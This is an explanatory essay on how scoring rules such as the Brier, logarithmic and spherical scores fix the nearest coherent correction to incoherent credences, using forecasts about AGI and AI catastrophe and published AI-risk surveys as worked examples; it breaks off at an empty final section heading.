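# How the choice of scoring rule determines the nearest coherent correction to incoherent credences

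## Credences, coherence and scoring rules

A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, given as a number from 0 to 1. Someone with a credence of 0.7 in rain tomorrow is 70% confident that it will rain. Forecasters often give credences in several connected claims, and these can contradict one another even when each looks sensible alone. One way to repair such a forecast is to move to the nearest set of credences that obeys the laws of probability. Philosophers and statisticians measure "nearest" using a scoring rule, which is a formula for grading forecasts, and there are many to choose from.

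Take a forecaster with views about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people, and about the chance that AI causes a global catastrophe. She gives three numbers:

- AGI by 2040: 50%
- AI catastrophe by 2040: 5%
- AGI by 2040 and no AI catastrophe by 2040: 35%

If AGI arrives by 2040, a catastrophe either will or will not have happened by then. The 5% and the 35% should therefore add up to at least 50%. They add up to 40%, which is 10 percentage points short.

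The forecaster has to change at least one number. Lowering AGI to 40%, raising AGI without catastrophe to 45%, or raising catastrophe to 15% would each close the gap, as would countless ways of splitting the 10 points among the three claims. The choice matters to anyone who uses the forecast. Raising catastrophe to 15% triples the stated risk, while lowering AGI to 40% leaves that risk unchanged and implies a later timeline. The forecaster therefore needs a way to decide which numbers to change and by how much.

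### Coherent forecasts

A forecast is coherent if some probability distribution over the possible outcomes matches every credence in it, and incoherent otherwise. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) uses this definition for any finite list of claims. An outcome here is a consistent assignment of true or false to every claim in the list.

Sometimes incoherence is easy to spot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Probabilism* gives the example of a person who believes more strongly that a die will land on six than that it will land on an even number. Six is even, so no probability distribution can fit both beliefs. In longer lists of credences, finding the conflict may take some arithmetic, as with the three credences about AGI.

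Coherence only constrains how credences fit together, so a forecaster can be coherent while ignoring all the evidence. For example, credences of 1% in AGI by 2040 and 99% in no AGI by 2040 are coherent, and so are credences of 99% and 1%.

The simplest case has a claim and its negation. Each forecast is a point in a square, with the credence in the claim on the horizontal axis and the credence in the negation on the vertical axis. The outcome is the corner (1, 0) if the claim is true and the corner (0, 1) if it is false. The coherent forecasts are the points on the straight line between those corners, where the two credences add up to 1.

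```
credence in the negation

1.0 |●
0.9 |  \
0.8 |    \
0.7 |      \
0.6 |        \     × (0.7, 0.6)
0.5 |          \
0.4 |            \
0.3 |              \
0.2 | (0.6, 0.2) ×   \
0.1 |                  \
0.0 +--------------------●
    0.0                  1.0   credence in the claim
```

The two crosses are incoherent forecasts. The one above the line is from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and its credences add up to 1.3. The one below the line is from Joyce's *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism* (1998), and its credences add up to 0.8.

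The line is an instance of a general fact, which Predd and colleagues credit to the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti. A forecast is coherent exactly when its list of credences is a weighted average of the possible outcomes, each written as a list of truth values (1 for true, 0 for false). This is because a probability distribution gives each outcome a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and the probability of a claim is the total weight of the outcomes in which it is true. That total is the weighted average of the claim's truth values. For example, (0.7, 0.3) is 0.7 times (1, 0) plus 0.3 times (0, 1).

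The coherent set for a list of claims contains every coherent forecast for those claims. For a claim and its negation, the coherent set is a line. For three claims of which exactly one must be true, Joyce's *Accuracy and Coherence* describes it as a triangle with corners at (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The AGI forecast, (0.5, 0.05, 0.35), is also a point in a cube, but more than one of its claims can be true at once, so its possible outcomes are at other corners. AGI without catastrophe, for instance, is the corner (1, 0, 1), because the first and third claims are then true.

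A repair moves a forecaster's credences from a point outside the coherent set to a point inside it, but the laws of probability do not determine which point. From (0.6, 0.2), she could keep the 0.2 and move to (0.8, 0.2), or keep the 0.6 and move to (0.6, 0.4). She could also add the same amount to both and reach (0.7, 0.3), or divide each by their sum and reach (0.75, 0.25). Of these, (0.7, 0.3) is the nearest in Euclidean distance. Whether Euclidean distance is the right choice depends on what the distance is supposed to measure, and for forecasts the natural candidate is accuracy.

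### Scoring rules and strict propriety

A scoring rule is a formula that gives a forecast a penalty once the outcome is known, so lower scores are better. Some authors flip the sign and treat the score as a reward, but Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, note that most recent work uses penalties. A scoring rule is additive if its total penalty is the sum of separate penalties, one for each claim.

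The most obvious rule is absolute error, which sets the penalty at the distance between the credence and the truth value. A credence of 0.6 is penalized 0.4 if the claim is true and 0.6 if it is false. The philosophers Patrick Maher and Paul Horwich have defended this rule as the right measure of accuracy, but a small calculation from Predd and colleagues shows that it has a serious flaw.

Suppose a forecaster's real credence in a claim is 0.6, and she is considering announcing 0.65 instead. Her expected penalty for each announcement is the average of the two possible penalties, weighted by her real credence. If the penalty is the squared distance from the truth, she expects 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24 for announcing 0.6 and 0.6 × 0.35² + 0.4 × 0.65² = 0.2425 for announcing 0.65, so honesty is better. Under absolute error, the expected penalties are 0.48 and 0.47, so she does better by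 announcing 0.65.

| Announced credence | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 (her real credence) | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| 0.65 | 0.2425 | 0.47 |

Exaggerating therefore raises her expected penalty under squared error and lowers it under absolute error. A scoring rule is strictly proper when only stating your real credence minimises your expected penalty. Squared error is strictly proper, unlike absolute error.

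A little algebra shows that the example is typical. Write *p* for the real credence and *x* for the announced one. The expected squared error is

*p*(1 − *x*)² + (1 − *p*)*x*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*x* − *p*)².

The announcement *x* does not affect the term *p*(1 − *p*). The term (*x* − *p*)² is zero when *x* equals *p* and positive otherwise, so only announcing *p* minimizes the expected squared error. A misstatement of 0.05 raises that error by 0.05², or 0.0025, which is the difference between the two figures in the table. The expected absolute error is *p* + (1 − 2*p*)*x*. For a real credence of 0.6, this is 0.6 − 0.2*x*, which falls as *x* rises, so the forecaster does best to announce 1. The same is true for any credence above 0.5.

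The problem with absolute error gets worse when there are several claims. Joyce considers a fair die and the six claims about which face it will land on. The sensible credence in each is 1/6. Whichever face comes up, the absolute errors then add up to 5/6 for the true claim plus 5 × 1/6 for the false ones, or about 1.67. A forecaster who gives every face a credence of 0 is certain that the die will land on no face, yet her total error is always exactly 1, lower than that of someone with the right credences. Absolute error is therefore no guide to repairing an incoherent forecast, since moving from coherent credences to incoherent ones can reduce it.

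Joyce argues more generally that measures of accuracy should be strictly proper. If a rule is not strictly proper, some people with coherent credences will expect different credences to score at least as well as their own, even though they have learned nothing new. But any coherent credences could be the right ones to hold, for example if they match chances that a person knows, so a measure of accuracy should not undermine them in advance. Maher is among those who object, as Joyce acknowledges, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* describes strictly proper rules as the measures now most commonly assumed in this field.

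### The Brier and logarithmic scores

Strict propriety still leaves an unlimited supply of rules. Two of them matter most in practice.

The Brier score is the squared error from the example above, summed over all the claims. If *c* is the credence in a claim and *v* is its truth value (1 or 0), then

Brier score = sum over claims of (*v* − *c*)².

The Brier score is named after the meteorologist who proposed it in 1950 for grading weather forecasts. Some authors, including Joyce, divide the sum by the number of claims. For a fixed list of claims, this doesn't change which forecast scores better, because dividing every penalty by the same positive number preserves their order.

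The logarithmic score looks only at the credence that the forecaster gave to what happened. That is *c* if the claim is true and 1 − *c* if it is false. The penalty is minus the natural logarithm of that number:

logarithmic score = sum over claims of −ln(*c*) if the claim is true, or −ln(1 − *c*) if it is false.

Waghmare and Ziegel trace the logarithmic score to work by the statistician I. J. Good in 1952. It is also strictly proper. If someone's real credence is 0.6, their expected penalty is about 0.6730 for announcing 0.6 and 0.6784 for announcing 0.65.

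To see both formulas at work, suppose that AGI arrives by 2040 and no catastrophe follows by then. The forecaster's 50% and 35% were for claims that came true, and her 5% was for a claim that came out false. Her Brier score is 0.5² + 0.05² + 0.65² = 0.675. Her logarithmic score is −ln(0.5) − ln(0.95) − ln(0.35), or about 1.79. Nothing follows from the second number being larger, since the two scores are on different scales. What can be compared is how fast each penalty grows as a credence gets worse:

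| Credence in a claim that turns out true | Brier penalty | Logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 0.05 | 0.9025 | 3.00 |
| 0.001 | 0.998 | 6.91 |

Under the Brier score, a credence of 0.05 in a true claim is already close to the worst possible result. The penalty for a single claim can never exceed 1, so lowering the credence from 0.05 to 0.001 adds less than 0.1. Under the logarithmic score, the same change more than doubles the penalty, and a credence of 0 makes it infinite. When a claim comes true, the difference between having called it "very unlikely" and "practically impossible" therefore hardly affects the Brier score, but it can outweigh everything else in the forecast under the logarithmic score.

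The choice of scoring rule can reverse a verdict on who forecast better. Suppose two claims both turn out true. One forecaster gave each of them 0.05, while her rival gave one 0.5 and the other 0.001. The rival does better by the Brier score, with a penalty of about 1.25 against her 1.81, but worse by the logarithmic score, with about 7.60 against her 5.99. The rules disagree even though both are strictly proper and so reward honest forecasts. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that such disagreements can persist however much data comes in. They also report that the choice differs in practice between public forecasting platforms, with Good Judgment Open using the Brier score and Metaculus the logarithmic score.

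### From scoring forecasts to correcting them

The accuracy approach to coherence began with de Finetti, who showed in 1974 that under squared-error penalties, for any incoherent forecast, some coherent forecast receives a smaller penalty whatever happens. De Finetti had framed this as a game for money. In 1998 Joyce used this result to argue instead that incoherent credences are defective because they are further from the truth than they need to be.

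Predd and colleagues later extended the guarantee from squared error to every continuous, additive, strictly proper scoring rule. Their proof uses a measure of distance between forecasts, called a Bregman divergence, that each such rule generates. The forecaster with the 10-point gap can therefore be sure that a better forecast is available, whether the Brier score or the logarithmic score is used.

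The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) describes a worry that Aaron Bronfman first raised in unpublished work. Different legitimate scoring rules might favor different replacements for the same incoherent credences, and a replacement that is sure to do better under one rule might risk a very high penalty under another. Bronfman's objection is that a person in this position may be entitled to keep her incoherent credences.

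For the AGI forecast, we can calculate how the 10 points divide among the three claims under each rule, and how much of that division stays the same across rules. If the rules disagree, we also need to know whether the forecaster has more reason to adopt one correction than the others.

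## Checking that the stated probabilities conflict

The AGI forecaster's 5% and 35% seem too small to account for her 50%. To confirm this, she has to work out which combinations of credences the laws of probability allow. She also has to check that her numbers concern the same events over the same period, since many published AI forecasts seem to conflict only because they are about different questions.

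### Listing the possible outcomes

Whether her three claims are true depends only on whether AGI arrives by 2040 and whether an AI catastrophe happens by 2040. There are four possible outcomes, and each row of the table gives the truth values of her claims in one of them.

| Outcome by 2040 | AGI | AI catastrophe | AGI and no AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI and a catastrophe | 1 | 1 | 0 |
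| AGI but no catastrophe | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A catastrophe but no AGI | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Three claims give eight rows of ones and zeros, but four of them are contradictory. The row (1, 0, 0), for instance, would mean that AGI arrived and no catastrophe happened, yet "AGI and no AI catastrophe" was false. Credences in these claims can be incoherent only because those four rows are impossible. If all eight could occur, the claims would be logically independent and any three credences would be coherent.

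Since the coherent set contains every weighted average of these rows, we can test her forecast by looking for weights, or outcome probabilities, that add up to 100% and reproduce her three credences. Only one set of weights does so:

- AGI but no catastrophe gets 35%, because the third claim is true in that outcome alone.
- AGI and a catastrophe gets 15%, the remainder of her 50% for AGI.
- A catastrophe but no AGI gets −10%, because her 5% for catastrophe has to include the 15% above.
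- Neither gets 60%, which brings the total to 100%.

A probability cannot be negative, so her forecast is incoherent. The conflict arises because her credences for AGI and for AGI without catastrophe imply a 15% chance of AGI with catastrophe, which is three times the chance she gives to AI catastrophe of any kind.

The same steps work for any credences in these claims. Write *a* for AGI, *c* for catastrophe and *n* for AGI without catastrophe. The four weights, in the order of the list, are then *n*, *a* − *n*, *c* + *n* − *a* and 1 − *c* − *n*. None of them may be negative, so a coherent forecast must meet four conditions:

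*n* ≥ 0, *n* ≤ *a*, *a* ≤ *c* + *n*, *c* + *n* ≤ 1.

Her forecast breaks only the third, since 50% is more than 40%.

The coherent forecasts form a tetrahedron within the cube of all possible forecasts, with one face for each of the four conditions. Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, draw the equivalent shape for the claims that tomorrow will be warm, that it will be rainy, and that it will be both. They also connect each face to a bet. In the AGI example, one such bet is a contract that pays its holder $1 if a catastrophe happens and $1 if AGI arrives without one, but costs the holder $1 if AGI arrives. In the table's four rows, the holder ends up with $0, $0, $1 and $0, and so can never lose money. By the forecaster's own credences, however, the contract is worth 5 + 35 − 50 = −10 cents, so she should be willing to pay someone 10 cents to take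 it.

Solving for the weights by hand soon becomes impractical as the list grows, because each new claim can double the number of outcomes. Several sets of weights may also fit the same credences. A computer can still check for a conflict by linear programming, which either finds non-negative weights that fit the credences or shows that none exist.

### Catastrophe without AGI

The stated probabilities conflict even if an AI catastrophe can occur without AGI, which the third row of the table allows for.

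If we did make the assumption and deleted that row, the tetrahedron would collapse to a triangle, and *a* would have to equal *c* + *n*. This stricter condition matters for forecasts in which *a* is less than *c* + *n*. For example, credences of 40% in AGI, 10% in catastrophe and 35% in AGI without catastrophe are incoherent if a catastrophe requires AGI, but coherent if it can happen without AGI, because 5% can go to that outcome. The original forecast is incoherent in both cases.

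Whether to keep the row depends on how broadly "catastrophe" is defined. In a 2026 study from MIT FutureTech and the MIT AI Risk Initiative, a panel of 272 experts assessed 24 kinds of AI risk. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, the study defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than US$100 billion in losses, or civilization-scale damage to democracy or privacy. The experts judged 18 of the 24 risks more than 10% likely to cause catastrophic harm by 2030. Because a cyberattack could cause losses on that scale without AGI, someone could coherently accept all of those estimates and give AGI by 2030 a probability of 1%. The 18 probabilities add up to more than 180%, which is also coherent because several of the risks could cause a catastrophe in the same outcome.

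### The conditional forecast

Forecasters often break a risk into steps. Suppose that ours had given these three numbers instead:

- AGI by 2040: 50%
- AI catastrophe by 2040 given AGI by 2040: 25%
- AI catastrophe by 2040: 5%

The second is a conditional credence, the probability of a catastrophe given that AGI arrives. It equals the probability of both together divided by the probability of AGI, so the probability of both is 50% × 25% = 12.5%. Catastrophes without AGI can only add to this, so her credence in an AI catastrophe should be at least 12.5%. Her stated 5% is 7.5 percentage points below that minimum. To match it, the outcome with a catastrophe but no AGI, one of the four, would need a probability of −7.5%.

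Checking a conditional credence for coherence requires only multiplication, but scoring it requires an extra convention. It has no truth value if AGI never arrives, so it cannot have its own column of ones and zeros.

The same check works for longer chains. If someone multiplies the probability of AGI by the probability that it escapes control given that it arrives, and then by the probability of catastrophe given both, their direct estimate of the probability of catastrophe is incoherent if it is lower than the product. A higher estimate may be sensible if there are other routes to catastrophe. The two have to match only if the chain covers every route.

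### Dates and definitions

Anything that happens by 2040 has also happened by 2100, so a credence that something will happen by a given date should never fall when the date moves later. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its surveys of AI researchers relies on this when it treats a 5% risk within 100 years as a risk of at least 5% for all time. But a high credence for a later date doesn't require a high credence for an earlier one. Suppose the forecaster's 25% had been her credence that AGI, if it arrives by 2040, will *ever* cause a catastrophe. She would then need a credence of at least 12.5% in a catastrophe at some date, but her credence in one by 2040 could still be 5%.

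Readers can easily create a false conflict of this kind from survey results. AI Impacts, a research project, collected answers for its latest survey in December 2024 and published them in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2042. Asked whether future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, they gave an average probability of 18.3% and a median of 10%. The second question has no end date, so these answers would be compatible with a much lower probability of such an outcome by 2042.

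Differing definitions of AGI cause as much trouble as differing dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a panel of experts and successful forecasters. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. A footnote in the same report instead defines AGI as exceeding the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Someone could coherently expect a system to meet one of these definitions years before the other.

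The panel was asked whether more than half of its members would *agree* before 2100 that AGI exists, which is different from asking when AGI will exist. The median expert gave this an 80% chance and, supposing that it happens, gave 2050 as the median year. A single person who held both views would give agreement by 2050 a probability of 80% × 50% = 40%, and could still think that AGI itself would arrive earlier. The two answers therefore don't imply a 50% chance of AGI by 2050. According to a comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, which launched the panel, the institute revised an earlier report after the blogger titotal pointed out an error involving this kind of question about what a panel will conclude.

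The definition of "catastrophe" also varies. The MIT study counts a million deaths as a catastrophe, the AI Impacts question is about extinction or permanent disempowerment, and the Forecasting Research Institute has asked about the death of at least 10% of the world's population, according to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article. A forecaster should consider a million deaths at least as likely as the death of a tenth of humanity over the same period, and could reasonably consider it much more likely.

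Even one person's forecasts from different years may not be comparable. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023 2026*, which tracks people with at least two forecasts, reports that they often change their definition of AGI from one forecast to the next. They may also have changed their minds, which is not incoherent.

### Answers from different people

The most striking apparent conflict in AI forecasting comes from two questions in the AI Impacts surveys. One asks when unaided machines will be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. The other asks when machines will be able to do the same for every *occupation*. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the second milestone should come no later than the first. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report the opposite:

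| | All tasks | All occupations |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 survey, 10% chance | 2027 | 2037 |
| 2023 survey, 50% chance | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 survey, 50% chance | 2042 | 2098 |

The last row is from Portfolio, which adds that the survey's authors still cannot fully explain the difference.

The two questions seem to have gone to separate groups, so this is not a documented case of one person contradicting themselves. AI Impacts says it put the question about tasks to "some participants". In 2023, 1,714 of the 2,778 participants answered that question and 774 answered the one about occupations.

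The averages may still be evidence about individuals. Grace and colleagues averaged the respondents' probability distributions. If everyone would have given the occupations milestone at least as high a probability as the tasks milestone in every year, the averages would have had the same order. So if the survey split people at random and the two questions concern the same future, some respondents would probably have contradicted themselves when asked both. But it is doubtful that the questions concern the same future. Only people asked about tasks were told to assume that science continues without major disruption, so their answers are conditional credences. A person who thinks disruption likely could coherently give a later date for occupations. The occupations question also followed several about particular jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, which may have brought different obstacles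 to mind.

A second comparison in the same survey avoids the problem of definitions because it uses two wordings of a question about the same event. Half of the respondents named the year by which a milestone would have a given probability, and the other half gave its probability by a given year. For the question about all tasks, the first group's 50% point was 17 years away and the second group's was 34, so the wording evidently affects what people say. However, each respondent saw only one version, so nobody gave both answers.

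Medians can create a conflict even when the same people answer every question and all of them are coherent. Here are three forecasters, each of whom has closed the 10-point gap in a different way:

| | AGI | AI catastrophe | AGI and no AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 50% | 15% | 35% |
| Second forecaster | 50% | 5% | 45% |
| Third forecaster | 40% | 5% | 35% |
| Median | 50% | 5% | 35% |
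| Average | 46.7% | 8.3% | 38.3% |

The medians are exactly the incoherent three-claim forecast, though nobody in the group holds it. The averages are coherent, because an average of coherent forecasts is always coherent.

Averaging does not always preserve coherence when some of the credences are conditional. One person might give AGI 90% and catastrophe given AGI 5%, while another gives them 10% and 45%. Both put catastrophe at 5%, just above the 4.5% minimum implied by their other two credences. Their averages are 50% for AGI, 25% for catastrophe given AGI, and 5% for catastrophe, which is the incoherent conditional forecast.

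In the MIT study, according to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), experts rated the likelihood only of risks within their own expertise, so estimates for two different risks may come from largely different people and are hard to compare. The AI Impacts surveys are better suited to this check because, by AI Impacts' account, everyone who completed the survey answered two questions about extinction or something similar. The medians in 2023 were 5% on most versions of the questions and 10% on one, but neither agreement nor disagreement between medians shows whether individuals were consistent. Testing that would require comparing each respondent's two answers and checking that the questions are worded so that one answer constrains the other.

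Hess and Levine treat conflict within one person and conflict between experts as separate problems. When several experts are each coherent, the task is to merge their views. Correcting their pooled credences as if they belonged to one person ignores the coherence of each expert's own credences.

A conflict requires at least two connected credences from the same person. Insider.gr mentions an Anthropic employee who leads a safety research team and puts the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade above 10%. That credence cannot be incoherent on its own, but it would conflict with a 5% credence from the same person in an AI catastrophe of any kind over the same decade, since extinction is a catastrophe.

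### Rounding

Small gaps may come from rounding. In the table of three forecasters, the average credences of 8.3% and 38.3% add up to 46.6%, but the average for AGI is 46.7%. The unrounded averages are 8⅓%, 38⅓% and 46⅔%, and the first two add up to the third.

We can test whether rounding explains a larger gap by moving each number as far as the rounding allows in the direction that narrows the gap. If our forecaster rounds to the nearest 5 percentage points, her 50% for AGI could be as low as 47.5%, while her 5% and 35% could be as high as 7.5% and 37.5%. Those two add up to 45%, which is still 2.5 points short. In the conditional forecast, the lowest values for the first two numbers are 47.5% and 22.5%, which imply a probability of catastrophe of at least 10.7%, but her 5% could be at most 7.5%. Rounding therefore explains neither gap. Since she also gave all of her credences at once,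 with the same end date and the same meaning of AGI, both forecasts are incoherent.

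## Why the nearest coherent forecast scores better in every outcome

A forecaster with incoherent credences can lower her penalty in every possible outcome by moving to the nearest coherent forecast, provided she uses the distance that her own scoring rule generates. One forecast dominates another if it receives a lower penalty in every outcome, so the claim to prove is that the nearest coherent forecast dominates her original one.

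Predd and colleagues use a small example with two claims, E and F, where E implies F, as rolling a six implies rolling an even number. Either both claims are true, or only F is, or neither is. A forecast of 0.95 for E and 0.55 for F is incoherent, because E cannot be more probable than F. The nearest coherent forecast under the Brier score is 0.75 for both, since the closest point at which the two credences are equal is their average. Its penalty is lower in all three outcomes:

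| Outcome | Stated forecast (0.95, 0.55) | Nearest coherent forecast (0.75, 0.75) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| E and F both true | 0.205 | 0.125 | 0.08 |
| Only F true | 1.105 | 0.625 | 0.48 |
| Neither true | 1.205 | 1.125 | 0.08 |

The proof first shows that a penalty is a kind of distance from the outcome to the forecast. Geometry then does the rest.

### From a scoring rule to a curve

Take a single claim. Write *s*₁(*x*) for the penalty on a credence of *x* if the claim is true, and *s*₀(*x*) for the penalty if it is false. Someone whose real credence is *p* expects a penalty of

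*p* *s*₁(*x*) + (1 − *p*) *s*₀(*x*)

for announcing *x*. If we hold *x* fixed and plot this against *p*, we get a straight line that runs from *s*₀(*x*) at *p* = 0 to *s*₁(*x*) at *p* = 1. For an announcement of 0.95 under the Brier score, the line falls from 0.9025 to 0.0025.

Every possible announcement has its own line. Strict propriety means that, above any point *p*, the lowest line is the one for announcing *p* itself. Let *H*(*p*) be the height of that line at *p*, which is the penalty an honest forecaster expects. The curve *H* touches the line for *x* at *x* and lies below it everywhere else, so the curve bends like an arch. A straight segment between two points of the curve on either side of *x* has both ends below the line for *x*, so it passes below the curve at *x*, where the curve meets that line.

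The function φ(*p*) = −*H*(*p*) is strictly convex, which means that a straight line between any two points on its graph lies above the graph. Under the Brier score, *H*(*p*) = *p*(1 − *p*), so φ(*p*) = *p*² − *p*.

The lines are tangents to the curve, because they touch it without crossing and the continuity of the scoring rule ensures that the curve has no corners. We can therefore recover both penalties from φ by drawing the tangent at *x* and reading off its height at 0 and 1. Writing *v* for the truth value and φ′(*x*) for the slope at *x*, the penalty is

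*s*ᵥ(*x*) = −φ(*x*) − φ′(*x*)(*v* − *x*).

For the Brier score and a credence of 0.95, φ is −0.0475 and its slope is 0.9. The formula gives the correct Brier penalties: 0.0475 − 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.0025 if the claim is true and 0.0475 + 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.9025 if it is false. Conversely, any bounded, smooth and strictly convex φ yields a strictly proper rule, as long as the penalties stay continuous at 0 and 1.

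### From the curve to a distance

The Bregman divergence from *y* to *x* is the gap at *y* between the curve and the tangent drawn at *x*:

*d*(*y*, *x*) = φ(*y*) − φ(*x*) − φ′(*x*)(*y* − *x*).

A strictly convex curve lies above its tangents, so the gap is positive unless *y* equals *x*. The gap is the extra penalty that someone with credence *y* expects from announcing *x* instead of *y*. For the Brier score, the gap is (*y* − *x*)². For a forecast with several claims, we add the divergences for each claim and write *D* for the total.

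Unlike ordinary distance, a divergence can change depending on which point it is measured from. Under the logarithmic score, the divergence from 0.5 to 0.05 is about 0.83, while the divergence from 0.05 to 0.5 is about 0.49. Pettigrew (2018) says in *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* that squared distance is the only Bregman divergence that is the same in both directions.

We can now replace *y* with the truth value *v*. Comparing the formula for the divergence with the formula for the penalty gives

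*s*ᵥ(*x*) = *d*(*v*, *x*) − φ(*v*).

The last term is the penalty for being certain and right. It does not depend on the forecast, and it is zero under both the Brier and logarithmic scores. The penalty in an outcome is therefore the divergence from that outcome to the forecast, plus a constant. One forecast dominates another only if it is closer to every possible outcome.

### Projecting onto the coherent set

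Let *x* now stand for the whole stated forecast. Its projection, *q*, is the coherent forecast with the smallest divergence *D*(*q*, *x*). Such a forecast exists because the coherent set is closed and bounded, so a continuous function has a smallest value somewhere in it. It is unique because the divergence is strictly convex in *y*, so if two coherent forecasts tied for nearest, the forecast halfway between them, which is also coherent, would be nearer.

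Nielsen, in *On the Best Accuracy Arguments for Probabilism*, warns against conflating these reasons, since strict convexity alone does not guarantee a nearest point. His counterexample is the function on [0, 1] that equals (*x* − 1)² for *x* < 1 and equals 1 at *x* = 1. It is strictly convex and takes values arbitrarily close to 0, but it has no minimum.

Next, take any coherent forecast *y*, and move from *q* a small fraction of the way towards it. Every forecast along this path is coherent, because the coherent set contains the straight line between any two of its points. None of them can be closer to *x* than *q* is. The divergence to *x* therefore cannot fall as we set out, which means that its rate of change at *q* is at least zero. Differentiating gives

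sum over claims of [φ′(*q*) − φ′(*x*)](*y* − *q*) ≥ 0.

If we write out *D*(*y*, *x*) − *D*(*y*, *q*) − *D*(*q*, *x*) using the definition of a divergence, most of the terms cancel and leave exactly this sum. So

*D*(*y*, *x*) ≥ *D*(*y*, *q*) + *D*(*q*, *x*).

This is the generalized Pythagorean inequality. Under the Brier score, the three divergences are the squared side lengths of a triangle whose angle at *q* is at least 90°. When the angle is exactly 90°, the inequality becomes an equality, which is Pythagoras's theorem.

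Each possible outcome *v* is itself a coherent forecast, one that gives every claim its truth value. We can therefore put *v* in place of *y*:

*D*(*v*, *x*) ≥ *D*(*v*, *q*) + *D*(*q*, *x*).

Each penalty equals the forecast's divergence from the outcome plus a constant, so the projection's penalty is lower than the stated forecast's by at least *D*(*q*, *x*) in every outcome. That amount is positive because an incoherent forecast cannot equal its projection.

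In the example, *D*(*q*, *x*) is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08, and the table shows a reduction of exactly 0.08 in two of the outcomes. *Decomposing Bregman divergences* proves that the inequality becomes an equality when we project onto a set of forecasts that give certain claims equal credences. The outcomes in which E and F are both true or both false belong to such a set, along with (0.75, 0.75), so the reduction there is exactly *D*(*q*, *x*). The third outcome is outside that set, and its reduction is six times as large.

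### Other forecasts that dominate

Other forecasts besides the projection usually dominate the stated forecast too. Predd and colleagues compare the stated forecast with 0.6 for E and 0.9 for F, which receives 0.17, 0.37 and 1.17 in the three outcomes and beats the stated forecast in each. It does much better than the projection if only F is true and slightly worse otherwise.

The projection gives the largest guaranteed improvement. Someone whose real credences were *q* would expect the move from *x* to *q* to improve the score by *D*(*q*, *x*). By strict propriety, they would expect a move to any other forecast to improve it by less, so that move must improve the score by less than *D*(*q*, *x*) in at least one outcome. For instance, moving to 0.6 and 0.9 guarantees an improvement of only 0.035.

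No forecast dominates a coherent one. A coherent forecast matches some probability distribution, and every other forecast has a higher expected penalty under that distribution. Each of those other forecasts must therefore receive a higher penalty in at least one outcome. So once a forecaster has moved to the projection, no other forecast dominates it.

Under the logarithmic score, the nearest coherent forecast may not dominate a stated forecast that includes a 0 or a 1, because the slope of φ becomes infinite there. Suppose the forecaster had given E a credence of 1 and F a credence of 0.55. The nearest coherent forecast is 1 for both, which lowers the penalty from about 0.60 to 0 if both claims are true. But if E is false, both forecasts receive an infinite penalty, so they tie. Predd and colleagues handle such cases by giving a little probability to the outcomes that the forecaster had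 ruled out. A forecast of 0.9 for E and 0.95 for F dominates the stated one, because its penalty is about 0.16 if both claims are true and finite otherwise. A dominating coherent forecast always exists, even when the projection does not dominate.

### Why the direction matters

The projection minimizes the divergence from the coherent forecast to the stated one. Minimizing the divergence in the other direction, *D*(*x*, *y*), would pick the coherent forecast with the lowest expected penalty, using the forecaster's stated credence in each claim to calculate the expectation for that claim. But because her credences are incoherent, this expectation is not based on any probability distribution over the outcomes, and a low value does not ensure a low penalty in any particular outcome.

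Pettigrew considers measuring divergence in both directions, but the dominance theorem he cites covers only divergence from the coherent forecast to the incoherent credences. The proof depends on this direction because a penalty is a divergence from the outcome. Under the Brier score, both directions give the same correction. Pettigrew shows that this is also true of generalized KL divergence when the claims are exclusive and exhaustive, in which case the correction divides each credence by the sum of the credences.

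Reversing the direction can lose the guarantee under other rules, such as the spherical score. Its penalty for a credence of *c* is 1 − *x*/√(*c*² + (1 − *c*)²), where *x* is the credence given to what happened. Summing the penalties over the claims gives another continuous, strictly proper rule. For the forecast of 0.95 and 0.55, the projection under this rule is about 0.708 for both claims, while the reversed correction is 0.75 for both. The reversed correction is the average because, as Pettigrew proves for every additive Bregman divergence, the single number with the smallest total divergence from several credences is always their average.

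| Outcome | Stated forecast | Projection (0.708) | Reversed correction (0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| E and F both true | 0.227 | 0.151 | 0.103 |
| Only F true | 1.173 | 0.694 | 0.735 |
| Neither true | 1.314 | 1.238 | 1.368 |

If neither claim is true, the reversed correction does worse than the incoherent forecast it was supposed to repair.

### How the theorem developed

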